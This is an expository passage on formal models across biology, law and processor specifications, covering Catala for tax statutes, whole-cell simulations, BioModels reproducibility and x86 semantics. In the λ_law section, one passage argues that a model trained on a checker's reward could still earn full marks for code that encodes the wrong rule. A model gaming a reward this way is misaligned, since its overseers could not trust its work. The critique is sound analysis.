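Model checking has also led to laboratory experiments. In 2007 Jasmin Fisher, Nir Piterman, Alex Hajnal and Thomas Henzinger published a study of six cells from which the vulva of the worm *C. elegans* develops. Each cell takes one of three fates. In a normal worm the fates along the row are 3-3-2-1-2-3. This pattern depends on an inductive signal from a neighbouring cell and a lateral signal that the six cells send to one another.

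Fisher and colleagues wrote each cell as a small program with discrete states. Because the cells do not develop in sync, they checked whether every possible order of steps ends in the same pattern. For most mutations it did, but for some the outcome depended on which cell moved first. They looked for the cause and found that the pattern is stable when the inductive signal acts before the lateral one. They then examined real worms and found that the predicted delay was present in normal animals but missing in mutants with unstable patterns.

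This is good evidence for that part of the model, because the experiment could have contradicted it. The model checker covered every order of steps, which no set of experiments could do, but only for the interactions Fisher and colleagues had written down.

### Models of whole cells

A few groups have tried to write down everything in a cell. Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues (2012), in *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype*, modelled *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasitic bacterium with only 525 genes. They divided its life into 28 processes and used the mathematics that suited each one. For example, they treated metabolism as a problem of balancing chemical flows and the breakdown of proteins as a series of random events. In every simulated second the 28 sub-models run separately and then update 16 shared variables, such as the cell's mass and its stock of each molecule.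 The model explicitly assumes that the processes are nearly independent over less than a second.

Published accounts differ on how much of the model is based on measurement. Karr and colleagues describe more than 1,900 "experimentally observed parameters" from over 900 publications. Georgouli, Yeom and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, say that less than 30% of the parameters were derived from measurements. The figures may reflect different ways of counting, for instance if many of the values were measured in other species. Some measurements also conflicted. The reported DNA content of a cell was less than a third of the calculated mass of its single chromosome, so the team had to decide which figure to adjust.

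The simulated cells doubled at about the observed rate and had about the right chemical composition, but the model had been fitted partly to those data. Comparisons with other data are more informative, though some were loose. In one, 70% of the predicted concentrations of small molecules were within a factor of ten of recently measured values, and those measurements came from *E. coli*.

The model's mistakes were more useful. In a follow-up study, Sanghvi, one of the model's builders, and coworkers compared its predicted growth rates with those of real cells that each lacked one gene. As Georgouli and colleagues recount, the mismatches exposed genes with a wrong or missing function in the model, and reactions that could replace a lost one. The group also used the mismatches to predict new rate constants for several important enzymes. Measurements of these enzymes supported the predictions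 and showed that some of the values originally taken from the literature were wrong by up to four orders of magnitude.

Many of the model's processes are random, so the answer to a yes-or-no question can differ between runs. In *Designing minimal genomes using whole-cell models*, researchers removed each of 359 genes in turn and ran the simulation ten times per gene. For 41 of the genes, the cell divided in some runs but not in others. The researchers recorded the more common outcome, so they listed a gene as essential if the cell failed to divide in most runs without it.

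A later model of *E. coli* covers 1,214 genes, over 40% of those whose function is well described, and has more than 19,000 parameters. According to Georgouli and colleagues, all of these parameters came from experiments, so the model could be used to check whether the measurements agree with one another. Most do, but the published working speeds of ribosomes, which make proteins, and RNA polymerases, which make RNA, are too low to produce the growth rates that other laboratories measured. These values cannot all be true of the same cell, even though each might pass as domain knowledge on its own.

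Another approach is to simplify the organism. JCVI-syn3A is a bacterium whose makers cut its genome to 493 genes. Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, modeled its metabolism with differential equations and the activity of its genes as random events. Even in this small genome, 87 of the 452 genes that code for proteins had no clear function. Some reactions in the model have no known gene, so the team assumed that one of the uncharacterized proteins carries them out. Most of the rate constants came from related organisms, and the starting concentrations were estimates scaled largely from *E. coli*. Of 207 simulated cells, 33 ran out of a molecule they needed to take up and process sugar, and their metabolism stopped.

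That version tracked the positions of molecules in eight cells for only the first 20 minutes of their lives. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulate the whole cycle of about 100 minutes in three dimensions, including chromosome copying and cell division. Yates (2026) reports in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* that the simulated cycle lasted, on average, within two minutes of the real one. The model also reproduces measured RNA lifetimes and ribosome numbers. However, the team used imaging data to constrain growth, so the agreement on timing is not a fully independent test.

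ScienceBlog describes two shortcomings. The model does not let several ribosomes read one RNA molecule at the same time, so it makes slightly too little of some proteins, especially large ones. Nobody knows how this bacterium pulls its two chromosomes apart, so the programmers added an artificial force to push them apart. A proof that relied on this model would assume this force, which is specified as exactly as the rest of the model but is not known to exist in the cell.

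### Learned models of cells

Another kind of "virtual cell" is a neural network, with no list of reactions. Researchers train it on measurements of gene activity in millions of cells to predict how that activity changes when someone switches a gene on or off or adds a drug. In June 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, released State, a model trained on data from more than 100 million cells treated in these ways. Arc reported that State predicted the effects of treatments better than simple baselines on several large datasets.

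That year, an independent test of earlier models was less favourable. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders found that none of the seven deep-learning models they tested did better than deliberately simple rules. One such rule predicts the effect of altering two genes together by adding the effects of altering each alone. State was not among the seven models, so the two results do not contradict each other.

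Better accuracy would not by itself make such a network useful as domain knowledge. A network is an exact mathematical function, so one can prove things about its outputs. But it contains no statement such as "this protein blocks that gene" that a biologist could check separately, and its average error on past data does not limit its error for a new drug.

### Can other people run the published models?

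All of this assumes that a published model is complete enough to run. Tiwari and colleagues work on BioModels, a public collection in which curators rebuild published models. They tested 455 differential-equation models from articles in 152 journals. They wrote the equations of 389 models in SBML themselves and checked the other 66, which authors had submitted in that format, against the articles. They then ran each model in different software from the one its authors had used and tried to reproduce at least one of the article's main figures. Each model took about a week on average.

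The curators succeeded directly with 233 models (51%). They got another 40 (9%) to work by correcting mistakes through trial and error, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, a misplaced decimal point, or micromoles instead of nanomoles. For 90 models, they tried to contact the authors, who replied about 27 and helped get 13 (3%) working.

The remaining 169 models (37%) never worked. The curators found one or more causes for 99 of these: 52 lacked parameter values, 44 lacked starting amounts, and 36 had inconsistent equations. They could not tell what was wrong with the other 70.

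The sample was not random, because BioModels chose models according to funding, collaborations and curators' interests. Tiwari and colleagues think the true failure rate is probably higher, since curators were less likely to select models that looked unworkable at first. *Making PBPK models more reproducible in practice*, an article on models of how drugs move through the body, cites a much higher failure rate of more than 95% among over 1,200 models. That figure comes from a personal communication, so the 2021 audit is far better evidence.

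Writing a model in a formal language did not prevent these failures. Of the 66 models that authors submitted in SBML, 29 (44%) could not be directly reproduced. A program can check that an SBML file is well formed, but not that its numbers are the ones used to produce the published figure.

SBML also doesn't specify how long to run a model, what changes to make to it, or what to plot. A companion language, SED-ML, records these instructions. In *Verification and reproducible curation of the BioModels repository*, Smith, Malik-Sheriff and colleagues (2025) checked the collection's SED-ML files and found almost all of them invalid, mostly because they pointed to a model file that did not exist. Some SED-ML constructs also had no clear definition, and the work led to over 100 changes in the language's next version.

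After many repairs, 932 of 1,055 models (88%) gave matching results in at least two of five simulators. This doesn't show that the situation has improved since 2021, because these models had already passed curation, and for 579 of them the test was a generic run of ten time units that corresponds to no published figure. Smith and colleagues call the comparison "verification" and say it does not address whether a model is faithful to biology. The comparison is also weaker than a proof, because two simulators can share an error.

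For the first model in the collection, one simulator produced negative concentrations, which are impossible, and another did not. Both used the same equations and the same absolute tolerance, which limits how much error the simulator accepts in each step of its approximate solution. But only one of them scaled the tolerance by each starting amount. The formal description had no way to record this difference until Smith and colleagues had a new term added for it.

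### Clinical guidelines as formal protocols

A clinical guideline describes how to treat a given condition, and researchers have been turning guidelines into rules for computers since the 1980s. Arden Syntax, one of the oldest languages for this, expresses the logic of a rule in a standard form, such as "if the latest potassium level is below 3, send an alert". But it cannot standardize how to find "the latest potassium level" in a particular hospital's records. Programmers write that part between curly braces, and each hospital has to rewrite it, which specialists call the curly braces problem. It is a problem of designation, because the shared rule has no definite meaning for a patient until somebody ties its terms to local data.

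In 2006, Annette ten Teije and colleagues translated two real protocols, for jaundice in newborns and for type 2 diabetes, into a formal language for treatment plans. They then used a proof assistant to try to prove properties that any good protocol should have. The work exposed ambiguous or incomplete passages in the original texts.

Suppose a clinical guideline says "if the fever does not improve, change the antibiotic". A programmer needs to know how many hours to wait, how large a fall in temperature counts as improvement, and what to do if the patient is allergic to the second drug. An experienced doctor answers these questions at the bedside, often differently for different patients. The programmer can fill the first gap by writing "48 hours" into the code, but the guideline's authors may never have agreed on that number. Formalization is very good at finding such questions, but the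 answers have to come from medical evidence or from the guideline's authors.

Even a complete protocol describes only what doctors do. One can prove that it never prescribes two particular drugs together, but the patient may be getting one of them from another clinic. To prove that patients recover, K would have to include a model of the body, as it does in safety proofs for insulin pumps. But bodies vary much more than laboratory cells of a single strain.

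### What counts as a dangerous DNA sequence

Companies that make DNA to order also need a definition that biology does not provide. Many screen orders for a "sequence of concern", meaning one that could help someone cause serious harm. In practice, they compare each order with databases of sequences from listed pathogens and toxins. If the closest match is on the list, a specialist reviews the order and the customer.

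Software can apply such a rule exactly, because both the list and the measure of similarity are precise. But the requirement is about harm, and resemblance may be weak evidence of it, because pathogens share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives. In its 2024 screening framework, the US government planned to add sequences "known to contribute to pathogenicity or toxicity" from any organism. This is closer to what people are worried about, but a program cannot compute what is "known" from the sequence, because that depends on past experiments and expert judgement.

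No formal definition of harmful function exists to replace the lists. Such a definition would have to state what a sequence does inside a living cell, and what that cell then does to a person, an animal or a crop. Syn3A has fewer genes than any known natural cell that grows on its own, yet when Thornburg and colleagues modelled it in 2022, the functions of about a fifth of its protein-coding genes were unclear.

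## Statutes and tax rules written as programs

Legislators write the rules of a tax or benefit, often down to exact amounts, whereas biologists have to discover how a cell works. Much of the formal model of a tax or benefit therefore already exists as text, and lawyers and logicians have tried for decades to turn such texts into logic.

### From symbolic logic to Prolog

In 1957 the American lawyer Layman Allen proposed that people who draft laws should use symbolic logic to avoid unintended ambiguities. Suppose a benefit is open to anyone who is "over 60 and disabled or unemployed". An unemployed person of 30 qualifies if this means (over 60 ∧ disabled) ∨ unemployed, but not if it means over 60 ∧ (disabled ∨ unemployed). The brackets show which reading is intended. Allen also worked out a truth table by hand to prove that two sections of the US Internal Revenue Code were equivalent (Merigoux,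 Chataing and Protzenko, *Catala*, 2021). He did not want logic to replace judges, and thought courts should keep filling some gaps in legislation.

In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues translated much of the British Nationality Act into Prolog, a language in which a program is a list of rules of the form "conclusion if conditions". Under one rule, a person is a British citizen if they were born in the UK after the Act took effect and one of their parents was then a British citizen or settled in the UK. To determine whether someone is a citizen, Prolog finds the rules with that conclusion and checks their conditions against the facts about that person.

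The difficulty was negation. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the UK is presumed to have a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. If the parents later turn out to be tourists, the conclusion that the baby is a citizen no longer holds. In standard logic a new fact can never undo a valid conclusion, so Sergot and colleagues called this reasoning "nonmonotonic" and acknowledged it as a limitation of their approach.

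Critics such as Philip Leith, who worked in both law and computing, objected that lawyers argue about what a statute's rules are, rather than finding clear rules in it and applying them. Merigoux and colleagues add that logic programming never became common in the organizations that run legal software, partly because law is hard to translate into programs and partly because lawyers and programmers work so far apart. They designed Catala, a programming language for statutes, to handle exceptions and to help the two professions work together.

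### How Catala handles exceptions

Statutes usually state a general rule first and its exceptions later, sometimes many paragraphs later. In many programming languages, the programmer has to list the special cases first. Catala keeps the order of the statute and lets the programmer mark one rule as an exception to another. Internally, each rule has the form

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j :- c⟩

where j is the condition, c is the consequence and e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions. The program first works out which exceptions apply, and then proceeds as follows:

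- If exactly one exception applies, it wins. The program doesn't even check the condition j.
- If two or more apply, the program stops and reports a conflict.
- If none applies and j is true, the base rule holds and the result is c.
- If none applies and j is false, the rule gives no result.

An exception can have exceptions, so the rules for one quantity form a tree. Logicians call this reasoning default logic, because the general rule holds unless an exception applies. Sarah Lawsky, a legal scholar who worked on the project, had argued that a version with priorities between rules fits statutes best. In the most general version, a program can work out these priorities while it runs. Merigoux and colleagues tried this and dropped it because it was nearly impossible to explain, and the American and French statutes they examined did not need it.

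### A house sale under section 121

Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code exempts some of the profit that people make when they sell their main home. Under paragraph (a), the seller must have owned the home for a total of at least two years during the five years before the sale, and must have lived in it as their main home for a total of at least two years during the same five years. The time owned and the time lived there need not overlap. Paragraph (b)(1) caps the exempt profit at $250,000.

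Paragraph (b)(2)(A) raises the cap to $500,000 for a couple who file a joint tax return, if at least one spouse meets the ownership test, both meet the use test, and neither has used the exclusion for another sale in the previous two years. For a gain of $300,000, the rules work out like this:

| Seller | Excluded | Taxable |
|---|---|---|
| Single person who meets both tests | $250,000 | $50,000 |
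| Single owner who lived there for only 600 days | $0 | $300,000 |
| Single person who used the exclusion 18 months ago | $0 | $300,000 |
| Couple who meet all the conditions of (b)(2)(A) | $300,000 | $0 |
| Couple of whom only one meets the use test | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Unmarried widow or widower who sells 18 months after the death, if the couple met the conditions just before it | $300,000 | $0 |

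When only one spouse meets the use test, another paragraph sets the couple's cap at the sum of the caps each spouse would have had if unmarried, here $250,000 and $0. For a widow or widower, paragraph (b)(4) applies the conditions for couples as of an earlier date.

In Catala, the base rule sets the cap at $250,000, and an exception sets it at $500,000 when (b)(2)(A) applies. If the programmer forgot to mark the $500,000 rule as an exception, both rules would apply to the fourth seller in the table, and the program would report a conflict instead of picking an amount.

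Two genuine exceptions can also apply to the same sale. Someone whose spouse has died can still file a joint return for the year of the death. If they sell the house later that year, they may qualify under both (b)(2)(A) and (b)(4). Both paragraphs give $500,000, so a lawyer would see no problem, but Catala's rule treats the overlap as a conflict unless the programmer has ranked one exception above the other.

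The programmer must also decide how long "two years" is. The published code requires 730 days, citing a Treasury regulation, but that regulation also accepts 24 full months. Someone who used the house as a principal residence from February to July in each of four years would meet the regulation's test with 24 full months but fail the code's test, because those months contain only 725 days.

Merigoux and colleagues wrote their version of section 121 with tax lawyers in four two-hour sessions. It covers about 15% of the section and omits later paragraphs, such as the reduced exclusion for some people who move for a new job. They estimated that a small team could formalize the whole Internal Revenue Code in a few years. Part of one section is thin evidence for that estimate, even though a lawyer had picked the section as one of the hardest.

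### What the compiler proof covers

A compiler translates Catala into ordinary programming languages. Merigoux and colleagues used the proof assistant F* to check the most delicate step, which replaces default rules with constructs that other languages have. They proved that the translation preserves types, so an amount of money cannot turn into a date. They also proved that if a default rule evaluates to a value, its translation evaluates to the matching value. The proof took about 3,500 lines and a month of one person's work. They found that the theorem they first set out to prove was false and had to prove a different one.

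The proof leaves out some language features and the earlier steps of the translation. It also covers a model of the compiler rather than the compiler people run. The crucial part is only about 100 lines long in both the model and the real compiler, and the team relied on comparing them side by side to check that they match. Most importantly, the theorem relates one program to another, so if somebody types $200,000 instead of $250,000, the compiled program will contain the same mistake.

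People have to check the code against the statute. In the French administrations that Merigoux and colleagues studied, lawyers describe the rules in ordinary language, and programmers turn that description into code, often without looking at the statute. The description is often ambiguous, so programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers. In a file written in the Catala language, each paragraph of law appears directly above its code, which a lawyer and a programmer write together. *Catala: Moving Towards the Future of Legal Expert Systems* (Huttner and Merigoux, 2022) presents the language and this way of working as the two halves of the solution.

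Merigoux and colleagues tested how well lawyers can read the code by giving it to 18 French law students who had never programmed. They reversed one comparison in the code for section 121, putting ≥ where ≤ belonged. After a 15-minute question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of those seven had spotted the error. The researchers found this very encouraging for a two-hour session. But five of the seven had missed a mistake that could change someone's tax. A specialist who knows the statute and helps write the code should do better, though the study did not test that.

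### One month after 31 January

Even an ordinary phrase like "one month after 31 January" is ambiguous, because 31 February doesn't exist. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, split the calculation into two steps. The first adds a month, giving 31 February. The second applies a rounding rule, which changes the date to the last day of February or 1 March, or reports an error.

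In an ordinary year, Catala's previous date library calculated one month after 31 January as 3 March, because it counted three days past 28 February instead of rounding. It calculated one month after 1 February as 1 March, so an event that happened one day later had a deadline two days earlier. Monat and colleagues proved in F* that this cannot happen if nonexistent dates such as 31 February are always rounded up or always rounded down. But other familiar rules of arithmetic still fail. Adding one month to 31 March and then another gives 30 May or 1 June, depending on the rounding, while adding two months at once gives 31 May. Replacing two one-month additions with a single two-month addition in a program may therefore change a deadline.

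Some laws specify how to round a deadline that falls on a nonexistent date, such as 29 February 2022. French civil procedure rounds down, and certain European acts avoid the problem by treating every month as 30 days. Many laws don't specify the rounding, so the result can depend on the software. Under section 121, a surviving spouse gets the $500,000 cap only if the sale takes place "not later than 2 years after" the death. Suppose the death was on 29 February 2020 and the sale on 1 March 2022. Java's standard date library puts the limit at 28 February 2022, which makes the sale a day late and $50,000 of a $300,000 gain taxable. The date program in Coreutils, a common set of Unix tools, puts the limit at 1 March, so none of the gain is taxable.

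Monat and colleagues regard the choice of how to round a date as a legal interpretation, which citizens could challenge in court. Catala now stops with an error whenever it would have to round a date, unless the programmer has chosen a rounding rule. The team says this choice should come with a legal justification. They also built an analyser that looks for these cases before the program runs. It ignores cases where rounding cannot change the answer, such as checking whether a date plus one month falls on or before 15 March.

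Researchers tested an analyser that detects ambiguous date calculations on a Catala version of France's housing benefit, about 20,000 lines including the legal text. The analyser found two ambiguous calculations automatically and another 16 after the team had filled in some durations by hand, although ten of the 16 could only arise for dates before 2023. The age limits are ambiguous for people born on 29 February, so the team chose to round up and tried to ask the responsible agencies whether this was right. They suggest a better program would calculate the result both ways and give the claimant the more favourable one.

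### Vehicles in the park

A legislature can settle the date problem in one sentence. It is much harder to settle what ordinary words cover. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly applies to cars, but what about bicycles or toy cars? Hart distinguished a core of settled meaning from a "penumbra of doubt", in which a judge has to use discretion. The rule itself is easy to formalize:

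vehicle(x) ∧ in_park(x) → forbidden(x)

A rule that bans vehicles from a park is hard to formalize because "vehicle" is hard to define. A drafter could define it by engine capacity, but that definition fails for electric scooters, which have none. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that even apparently clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. If veterans want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, the truck is a vehicle by any ordinary definition, but it is far from clear that the rule should keep it out.

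Court decisions can narrow the doubt. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) explains the philosopher John Horty's account, in which each judgment ranks the reasons for and against. Suppose a court has banned mopeds because they are fast enough to endanger pedestrians, and has held that this danger outweighs their recreational use. A later court must then ban a motorized scooter that is just as dangerous. It may not ban a child's tricycle, since the reason for the ban is absent. An ambulance raises a new consideration, so the court may decide either way, and its decision adds to the ranking.

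Heydari and Leowald expect the verifiable part of the law to grow as such decisions accumulate, but one of their examples shows that this growth isn't steady. A US appeals court ruled that a dredge was not a "vessel" because it thought an earlier decision about a construction platform settled the question. The Supreme Court then held that the dredge was a vessel. New technology also keeps producing cases that no court has ranked.

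### Contested terms as inputs

The usual way to program a rule that contains contested terms is to leave each one as an input, which somebody must set to true or false before the program runs. Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026), in *Machina Pauliana*, do this for Article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act, using language models to set the inputs. When a company goes bankrupt, Article 42 lets the insolvency practitioner cancel certain earlier transactions that harmed creditors. For example, a director might have bought the company car a few months before the bankruptcy, paying only by writing off a debt that the company supposedly owed them.

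The practitioner must show that the transaction was a voluntary legal act, that it harmed the creditors, and that the debtor knew or should have known it would. If the debtor received something in return, the practitioner must show that the other party also knew or should have known this. For some transactions in the year before the bankruptcy, the law presumes this knowledge unless someone rebuts it.

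Boven and colleagues wrote these conditions in Catala with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. The program combines the conditions and calculates the one-year period, rounding down when it counts back from 29 February. A language model extracts the dates and basic facts from a description of the case. Three other routines decide whether the act was voluntary, whether it harmed creditors and who knew what. These routines can search 846 Dutch judgments for similar cases.

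The researchers tested three language models on ten cases from outside the collection. Six or seven of the ten verdicts matched the court's, depending on the model and how many judgments it used. Using more judgments made no clear difference. The models did fairly well on whether an act was voluntary but poorly on knowledge, where their combined score for precision and completeness never exceeded 0.25 out of 1. Ten cases are too few for a reliable success rate. Most also came from a journal that selects legally interesting cases, so routine ones might be easier.

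In one case, a model's explanation wrongly placed a 2005 transaction within a year of a 2009 bankruptcy. The Catala program compared the dates and correctly did not apply the presumption. But the final verdict was wrong, because all three models classified the debtor's knowledge as unproven. The court had treated it as established because the other side had not disputed it enough. In another case, two models cited the same precedent and reached opposite conclusions about whether creditors had suffered.

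The Catala program guarantees that the verdict follows from the inputs. The language model still has to answer the hardest legal questions, but the program lets a lawyer see exactly which of its answers to dispute.

### Duties, permissions and deadlines

Catala is designed to calculate results, such as an amount of tax or whether someone is eligible. Many other laws impose duties, and a duty can remain in force while somebody is breaking it. A tenant who hasn't paid the rent still owes it, so "the tenant must pay" and "the tenant pays" need different representations.

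Heydari and Leowald propose λ_law, an extension of Catala's core that marks a statement as obligatory, permitted or prohibited. One obligation can also lead to another. Suppose a landlord who receives a deposit must put it in a protected account, and that obligation creates a second duty to tell the tenant where the account is. The system can then derive the second duty from the receipt of the deposit.

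The proposal also adds operations on time, with explicit rounding as in the work of Monat and colleagues. In German law, a one-month period that starts with an event on 31 January ends on the last day of February. If that day is a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday, the deadline moves to the next working day. An event on 31 January 2026 would give a deadline of Monday, 2 March, because 28 February was a Saturday.

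A checking program would test general properties of rules written as programs, for instance that no deadline falls before the event that triggers it. It would use an automatic solver to search for a set of dates that breaks the property. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for every possible input.

For open-textured rules, the checker would examine only the structure of an argument. For example, whether Congress may regulate an activity under the US Constitution can depend on five factors, including whether the activity is economic. The checker could confirm that an argument addresses all five in the right order, but not that it is right about any of them.

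Language models would write the λ_law code, and the checker's verdicts would help to train them. Heydari and Leowald say this reward is impossible to game in the relevant sense, because the checker rewards only what it can certify. That seems too strong, since a model could still get full marks for code that encodes the wrong rule if the tests did not cover the difference. They acknowledge elsewhere that the checker would faithfully verify the consequences of a wrong rule. They have not yet benchmarked the design against other legal AI systems.

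*Law And Order* (2026) deals with this gap more directly for tax forms. Language models translate a form into Lean, and a model then compares each cell's code with the English instruction and explains any mismatch so that the code can be repaired. The comparison addresses the right question, but its result is a model's judgement, not a proof.

### Use by tax and benefit administrations

Tax and benefit offices already apply much of the law through programs, but these are seldom written in languages with a formally defined meaning. In France, social benefits depend on about 6.9 million lines of COBOL, a language from 1959, and unemployment insurance on 1.3 million lines of Java. Some official programs are still secret, even though a 2016 law requires administrations to publish their code.

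The French tax authority calculates income tax in its own language, M, which dates from 1990. It has published the code. *Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts* (Merigoux, Monat and Gaie, 2020) gives M an exact formal meaning and tests it on the authority's data. Researchers later built a modern compiler for M, called Mlang, and checked it against the authority's private tests. By 2021 the authority was moving its production system to Mlang. This is probably the clearest case of formal methods entering the everyday work of a tax office, although the formal definition came about 30 years after the program.

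Catala has had less official use. In October 2025 its page in OCaml's public software index, *package catala*, described it as a research project with an unstable compiler that lacked some features. The researchers' versions of French family and housing benefits reconstructed the law and were separate from the programs used to pay people. The French government's online benefits simulator uses OpenFisca, a public library of tax and benefit rules written in Python. A comparison with Catala exposed an error in the simulator.

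The Dutch government maintains two projects of this kind, RegelRecht and RegelSpraak. RegelSpraak is a restricted form of Dutch, developed at the tax administration, that people can read and computers can execute. Boven and colleagues cite both as practical examples in tax law and note that Dutch private and insolvency law remain largely unexplored.

In the United States, tax calculation relies mainly on conventional software. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) reports that only about a dozen tax engines have ever been built, very few of them in the past two decades. Their programmers translated the rules by hand from federal and state tax codes that total more than 75,000 pages.

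### Encoding as interpretation

Catala's developers have said that the language is meant to achieve "semantic equivalence with the law itself". COHUBICOL's *Catala*, a review by a research project on computational law, gives reasons to doubt that this is possible. Programmers usually lack the authority to decide what a law means, so treating their code as authoritative would be a problem. The meaning of a provision also depends on court rulings and fundamental rights that do not appear in its text. When courts change their interpretation, someone has to update the code, even if the legislature hasn't changed the text.

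Some of the work on Catala supports this objection. Merigoux and colleagues wrote in 2021 that an executable version of a law removes the need for an expert to interpret its implicit meaning. But the 2024 paper on dates, which Merigoux co-wrote, treats even a rounding rule as a legal interpretation. The 730-day test in section 121 was also an interpretation, and separate encodings of the same statute, whether by people or AI models, often differ in such choices.

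Supporters can reply that administrations must interpret the law anyway to pay benefits and collect taxes. A programmer who relies on Java's date library has already chosen a rounding rule, perhaps without knowing it. In Catala, the choice appears next to the paragraph of law it interprets, where a lawyer can find it and an official can be asked to justify it.

This is a convincing reason to use such code where an office would calculate the result by computer anyway. It doesn't give the code legal authority, so if a court finds that a taxpayer owes a different amount from the one the program calculated, the program has to change. The reason also applies much less to rules like Article 42, where judges rather than software have decided the contested cases.

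## Processor specifications and the behaviour of physical chips

A chip company writes the rules for its processors and also designs the processors that have to follow them. This gives it more control than a legislature, which writes a tax rule but cannot control how courts will read it. The company's rules make up the instruction set architecture (ISA), which lists the instructions a program may use and defines what each one does to memory and to the registers, which hold the numbers the processor is working on. The ISA does not specify how a chip produces these results or how long it takes. Programmers can therefore write x86 code without knowing the design of any Intel or AMD chip, and engineers can make the next chip faster without breaking old programs.

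### Writing down an instruction

Intel and AMD publish the official x86 rules in manuals that mix prose with pseudocode. Arm, whose architecture most phones use, writes its rules in its own formal language. Alastair Reid took the files Arm uses to produce its manuals and derived versions of the rules that a computer can run. Researchers have also described Arm, x86 and the open architecture RISC-V in Sail, a language designed for describing instruction sets.

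The RISC-V instruction "add x1, x2, x3" adds the numbers in registers x2 and x3 and puts the sum in x1. The rule, which *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) takes over from the official Sail specification, comes down to one line:

X(rd) = X(rs1) + X(rs2)

X(n) is the content of register n, rs1 and rs2 are the source registers, and rd is the destination. The full specification must also cover edge cases. Registers on a 64-bit processor hold 64 bits, so adding 1 to the largest possible number gives 0. Register x0 always holds 0, so writing a sum to it has no effect.

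*sail-x86* (Ueyama and Shinagawa, 2026) presents the most complete formal description of x86 so far, covering 4,043 of the 4,218 instructions in Intel's manual. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did most of the translation in about four weeks. It also wrote the tests, which could have repeated errors in the translation, so the researchers took the correct answers from real hardware. They ran about 140,000 tests on an Intel chip and a similar number on an AMD chip. They also started Linux and Windows 95 on an emulator generated from the description, which exposed errors that tests of single instructions had missed, for example when data lay across the boundary between two pages of memory.

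One mismatch turned out to be an error in Intel's manual. The instruction "SHL EAX, CL" shifts the lower half of a 64-bit register left by the number of places stored in CL. On x86, writing to the lower half also clears the upper half. According to the manual's pseudocode, a shift by zero places wrote nothing, so the upper half would keep its contents, but the real chips cleared it. Intel corrected the pseudocode in June 2026.

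The instruction BSF, which finds the position of the lowest 1 in a binary number, was a less clear case. For zero, which contains no 1, Intel's manual leaves the result undefined, while AMD's specifies that the destination register keeps its old value. The emulator returned 0, as Intel's manual allows, and Linux failed to start because it relies on the old value. Ueyama and Shinagawa adopted AMD's rule, which both chips follow. A proof that uses this rule is correct for the chips they tested, but Intel has not promised that its future chips will behave this way.

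Such a description can settle questions about real programs. The researchers asked another AI model to shorten pieces of handwritten machine code from seven widely used programs. They proved 714 of its 789 proposals equivalent to the originals and found counterexamples to 41. In a similar experiment, the original code computed a × b / 255 and rounded down, but the proposed replacement used a common formula that rounds to the nearest whole number. For a = 128 and b = 1, the original gives 0 and the replacement gives 1.

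### Checking a chip design against the rules

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes made mistakes in division. It calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The division circuit looked up each step in a table, and five entries that it sometimes needed were missing. Intel offered replacements, at a cost of $475 million, and later funded academic research on formal verification.

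Division suits formal verification well because the right answer is undisputed and a proof can cover every pair of numbers, when there are far too many to test. However, formal descriptions of instruction sets do not always include it. Sail has no built-in arithmetic for numbers with a fractional part, so Ueyama and Shinagawa left these calculations, including the instruction that failed on the Pentium, to ordinary program code outside the formal model.

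For a whole processor, engineers need a definition of what it means to follow the ISA. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, gives one for simple processors that finish at most one instruction per clock cycle. The ISA moves from one state to the next with each instruction, and the chip does so with each clock cycle. For every starting state σ of the chip, the definition requires

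visible(IMPL\*|φ(σ)) = ISA\*(visible(σ))

Here "visible" refers only to the chip's registers and memory. ISA\* is the sequence of states the rules prescribe. IMPL\*|φ is the sequence of states the chip goes through, sampled only in cycles when an instruction finishes. The registers and memory must also stay unchanged in all other cycles.

Hardware engineers can check a property of a chip's design with a model checker before anyone manufactures the chip. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) does this for a small RISC-V design by connecting its Sail specification to the industry's usual tools. A specification may itself contain mistakes. Reid checked Arm's specification for its smaller processors against separately stated properties and found twelve defects, two of which affected security.

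### Two processors and one memory

A Sail description covers a single processor. When several processors share a memory, a separate memory model has to determine which values each can read. In a standard example, x and y are both 0 at the start:

| Processor 0 | Processor 1 |
|---|---|
| Write 1 to x | Write 1 to y |
| Read y | Read x |

It seems impossible for both processors to read 0. If the four steps happen one after another, the last must be a read, because each processor writes before it reads. By then both writes have happened, so this read returns 1. But on real x86 chips both reads can return 0, as Sewell, Sarkar and colleagues, in *x86-TSO*, explain. A write to memory is slow, so each processor first puts it in a private queue, the store buffer, and carries on:

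1. Processor 0 puts "x = 1" in its buffer.
2. Processor 1 puts "y = 1" in its buffer.
3. Processor 0 reads y from memory and gets 0.
4. Processor 1 reads x from memory and gets 0.
5. The two writes reach memory.

Suppose two processors each set their own flag from 0 to 1, then read the other's flag and update a bank account only if it is still 0. If every write reached memory at once, the two could never update the account at the same time. On an x86 chip they can, because each write may still be waiting in a buffer when the other processor reads the flag. A memory model that forbade this outcome could be used to prove a faulty program correct. The programmer can prevent the outcome by putting the instruction MFENCE between the write and the read, which makes the processor wait until its buffer is empty.

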